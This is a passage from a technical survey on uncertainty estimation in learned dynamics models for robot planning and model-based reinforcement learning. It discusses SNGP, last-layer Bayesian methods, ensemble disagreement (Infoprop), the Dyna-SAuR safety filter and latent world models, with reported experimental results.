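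These penalties conflict when two recordings lie within r of each other, because a function that curves upward throughout a region has at most one minimum there. Training can then satisfy the penalties only partially. The penalties also apply only near the data, so they don't constrain the network farther away. In two illustrative two-dimensional datasets, η still rose to nearly 1 away from the recordings.

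The researchers then trained the model on five noisy five-second recordings of a mass on a damped spring. An ensemble of five networks was at least ten times less accurate than the new model, even near the training data. However, the new model had a built-in constraint that the rate of change of position is the velocity. A version with this constraint but no Σ was also highly accurate, so the gain in accuracy came from the physics rather than from distance awareness.

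Djeumou and colleagues trained a model of a real six-rotor drone on three minutes of manual flight. A controller using the model accurately followed aggressive paths at nearly twice the highest speeds and tilt angles in the training data. They credit the known physics in f for the model's accuracy beyond its data. A planner that rejected everything outside the recorded range would have ruled out these flights, so the metric needs to be chosen carefully.

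The spread produced by the random disturbances also understates a persistent error over a long rollout. Suppose Σ is constant at 1 metre per square root of a second, and f is wrong by 1 metre per second. The predicted standard deviation after t seconds is √t metres and the error is t metres. They are equal after one second, but after 100 seconds the standard deviation is 10 metres and the error is 100 metres.

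### Parts and relatives of SNGP and Laplace methods

*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) comes closest to testing SNGP in this setting, but it uses SNGP to predict trajectories without a planner that searches against the model. It lists five settings that SNGP adds to an ordinary network: the spectral norm limit, the number of power iterations, the number of random cosines, the kernel's length scale and the prior on the last layer. An engineer who wants to use SNGP as a dynamics model has to choose all five, and recordings of familiar motions are a poor guide to choosing the settings that control uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

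*Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) tests spectral normalization on its own. Reparameterization policy gradient methods improve a policy by calculating, through every step of a rollout, how a small change in the policy's weights alters the predicted reward. If each step stretches a small change by a factor of 1.5, twenty steps stretch it by about 3,300, and the calculation becomes unreliable. Without spectral normalization, the method did not give acceptable results. Normalizing only the dynamics model worked slightly better than normalizing only the policy.

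The same treatment made MBPO (model-based policy optimization) perform worse. MBPO trains a policy on simulated experience without differentiating through the model, so it gains nothing from smoother gradients. One possible reason for the harm is that a smooth model cannot represent abrupt changes. For the mass that bounces off a wall, the next velocity changes by 4 metres per second at a single position, and a model that makes this change within a millimetre needs a slope of 4,000 per second. The experiment concerns smoothness rather than distance awareness, because spectral normalization does not prevent feature collapse in ordinary layers.

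*Bayesian Layers* (2018) tests a Bayesian dynamics model in PlaNet, which plans with a model learned from images. It replaces the fully connected layers in PlaNet's transition function with layers that have a Gaussian distribution over their weights. On a simulated running cheetah, the modified version scored 614, the same as the original, so adding uncertainty did not hurt performance. However, equal scores on a familiar task don't show how good the uncertainty estimates are in unfamiliar states.

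The planner in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) arranges skills such as picking, placing, pulling and pushing into long sequences. For each skill, a critic estimates the probability of success from the state and the action, and the planner maximises the product of these probabilities. Critics can give falsely high values in unfamiliar states, so after training, SCOD (sketching curvature for out-of-distribution detection), a method related to Laplace approximations, puts a Gaussian around each estimate. The planner can then discard estimates with high uncertainty.

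The dynamics models in this planner are deterministic and do not estimate their uncertainty. If a model wrongly predicts that a pushed block ends up in a position similar to those in the next critic's training data, SCOD will not flag the error.

### Last-layer uncertainty over long rollouts

Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, studied variational Bayesian last layers, the close relative of last-layer Laplace. Their model predicts

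s_{t+1} = s_t + Wᵀφ(s_t) + noise

with a Gaussian over the last-layer weights W. For each rollout they draw W once and keep it, so that every rollout follows one consistent hypothesis about the system. This matters for the predicted spread. Suppose the uncertainty in W gives each step a standard deviation of 0.01, and the features hardly change. With a fixed W, the errors all point the same way, and the standard deviation after 100 steps is 1. With a new draw at every step, they partly cancel, and it is only 0.1.

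The usual training loss applies a Gaussian log loss to each step separately, starting from a recorded state. Brunzema and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this loss. It never exposes the network to the errors it will make in its own rollouts, and a few large errors can distort the noise estimate. The distortion arises because the log loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. For example, if 95 errors have a size of 0.01 and five have a size of 0.1, the estimated standard deviation is 0.024, more than twice the typical error.

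They replace the log loss with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|

where y is the outcome and X and X' are independent draws from the prediction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second prevents the prediction from collapsing to a point. A large error increases this score linearly, not quadratically. They also train on the model's own rollouts, here 40 steps long.

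The table gives median results on data from the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that has to balance.

| Training loss | Squared error after one step | Error after 100 steps | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on single steps | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 |
| CRPS from recorded states | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| Log loss on own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| CRPS on own rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 |

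Training on rollouts doubled the squared error of a single step but made the error after 100 steps up to 18 times smaller. An engineer who compares dynamics models by their one-step error would therefore choose the wrong one for long rollouts. Checking the uncertainty of each step can also favour a different model from checking the whole rollout. The model with the smallest long-run error had the worst median log loss for single steps, −0.7, compared with −8.3 for ordinary training.

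Brunzema and colleagues tested 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic. Training on rollouts with the log loss failed on every chaotic system, while training with the CRPS was stable. On several systems, however, the CRPS version's intervals contained the true path less often than those of a rival loss. Brunzema and colleagues suggest regularizing more strongly towards the prior to address this.

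The study is good evidence that rollouts need their own training and testing, but weaker evidence about safety with a planner, because no planner chose the inputs. It also used only one type of model, so it doesn't compare last layers with ensembles or Gaussian processes.

### Learning only where the model is certain

The most extensive recent experiments treat uncertainty as a boundary. Frauenknecht and colleagues use an ensemble and a method called Infoprop, which separates noise in the system from disagreement between the members. For one predicted quantity, it works as follows:

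1. Combine the members' predictions into one, giving more weight to members with a smaller variance. Let V be the combined noise variance.
2. Compute D, the average squared difference between the members' means and the combined mean.
3. Compute the remaining variance R = VD/(V + D).
4. Use the entropy of a Gaussian with variance R, ½ log(2πeR), as the uncertainty score.

They apply their limits for single steps and whole rollouts to this score. If the members agree perfectly, D and R are zero and the score is as low as possible.

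The formula caps R at V, however strongly the members disagree, and this weakness matters for a search. The table compares two inputs, with all values as standard deviations.

| Input | Predicted noise √V | Disagreement √D | Remaining √R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and noisy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| Unfamiliar, with low predicted noise | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01000 |

The disagreement is a hundred times larger at the unfamiliar input, but the scores are almost the same, so nearly any threshold that the familiar input passes, the unfamiliar one passes too. The bounds on predicted variances in PETS don't prevent this if both noise levels occur in the training data. How often an ensemble has low predicted noise but strong disagreement is an empirical question, but training a policy for high reward could steer it toward such inputs.

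Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a successful application to the real Mini Wheelbot. In each round, the robot collected data, the researchers retrained the ensemble, and a policy learned to race inside the model before returning to the robot. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional planner based on a nonlinear model. The robot's fast, unstable motion makes this a demanding test of long rollouts. But because the planner is a different kind of controller, the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty limits contributed.

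Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, adds a safety filter that replaces each forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, the filter network outputs a number whose sign determines whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum. The larger the number's magnitude, the stricter the limit. For example, an output of 0.75 allows only commands of at least 0.5, while −0.25 allows all commands up to 0.5.

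The filter learns entirely inside the model. It earns 1 for every step on which the state is safe and the model is certain. When either condition fails, the rollout ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the rollout fails after T steps, the discounted total is

Q = (1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ)

so a high Q means a long time before failure. With γ = 0.99 and an expected total of 80, the expected time is at least 229 steps. These are steps in the model, not on the robot.

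The experiments used two simulated systems, with ten training runs on each. One was a cart that balances a pole and must reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, and the other was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors. Excluding the initial recordings, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods it was compared with, and at most one per run on the cart. One of those three methods, which used Infoprop without a filter, earned the highest rewards on both systems but failed far more often than Dyna-SAuR, so cutting off uncertain rollouts does not by itself keep the real system safe.

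The walker tests the premise that large errors occur only far from the data, because its feet constantly strike the ground and abruptly change its motion. These contacts occur in ordinary walking, so the model can learn them from recordings. The result shows that the method can work despite abrupt changes when the data contain them. It does not show whether the method can handle changes missing from the data, such as hitting a wall that the walker never reached in the recordings.

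Eisele and colleagues also tested which parts of the filter mattered. The compact description of the allowed actions had the largest effect, and extra training from states where earlier rollouts had failed led to fewer failures. These tests didn't vary the filter's uncertainty limit, so they don't show how many failures the uncertainty estimate prevented.

Eisele and colleagues list the difficulty of expanding the region of certainty in high dimensions as a limitation. On the cart, the region grew from the initial recordings to the distant goal. On the walker, it grew less and the rewards stagnated. The walker's states and actions are described by 23 numbers in total, and even if each were divided into only two ranges, there would be 8.4 million combinations to explore.

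### Distance in latent world models

A robot cannot usefully measure distance between raw camera images, so many world models first compress each image into a latent state, a short list of learned numbers. Berger and colleagues studied the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) in Dreamer, a widely used family of systems that train a policy on imagined rollouts. In their version, each 64 × 64 pixel image has 12,288 colour values, while the latent state has 200 numbers that carry the history and 30 that the newest image can change.

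The encoder has to discard most of the image, and the training loss influences what it discards. One loss term is the divergence between the latent state predicted before the image arrives and the one inferred after it. For Gaussians with a variance of 1, this divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Moving the latent state 3 units away from the prediction therefore adds 4.5 to the loss, and it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error for the image or the reward by more than that. A small patch of oil on the workshop floor changes few pixels, so the encoder may give the oily floor the same latent state as a dry one. In that case, no distance or ensemble in latent space can distinguish them.

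Latent distances also have no natural unit. If the encoder multiplies every latent value by ten and the rest of the model adjusts, the predictions and training loss stay the same, but every distance becomes ten times as large. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics* therefore proposes a metric derived from the variational model as the penalty for offline learning. Such metrics typically measure a small latent step by how much it changes the model's output. This removes the dependence on scale, but it cannot restore differences that the encoder has discarded.

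Berger and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement reflects long-run error in such models. They trained RSSMs on four simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. For each run, they selected ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high. From each state, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps and compared the decoded body positions with those the simulator produced for the same actions.

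| Starting states | Disagreement during the rollout | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Low disagreement | Stays low | Grows |
| High disagreement | Starts high, then quickly falls to the same low level | Grows |

Berger and colleagues attribute the fall to an attractor in the transition model, which moves unfamiliar states back towards well-known ones whether or not the real body would go there. In contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical states became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement stayed high. The premise that a score stays meaningful along a rollout therefore seems to hold better for physical states than for latent ones.

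Judging a rollout by its highest disagreement would catch rollouts that start in unfamiliar states, but not those that start in familiar ones, because their disagreement stays low even as the error grows. The experiment also can't measure how many unfamiliar states the ensemble misses from the beginning, because Berger and colleagues used the ensemble's own disagreement to select the unfamiliar states.

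In imagined rollouts, the model also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, but its predictions were accurate when new images corrected the latent state at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions coincide with successful behaviour, so the predicted reward is too high when a rollout drifts towards them. A policy trained on such rollouts can learn to prefer actions with poor real consequences, even though the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low.

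Some of the evidence is qualitative, such as the attractor seen in two-dimensional projections of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues call these findings observations rather than definitive results. Imperfect decoding of body positions could also add to the measured error, though positions decoded with the help of new images stayed accurate from familiar starts. A second version of the model, with discrete latent variables, behaved similarly. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause lies in how variational models learn their latent states, and expect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it.
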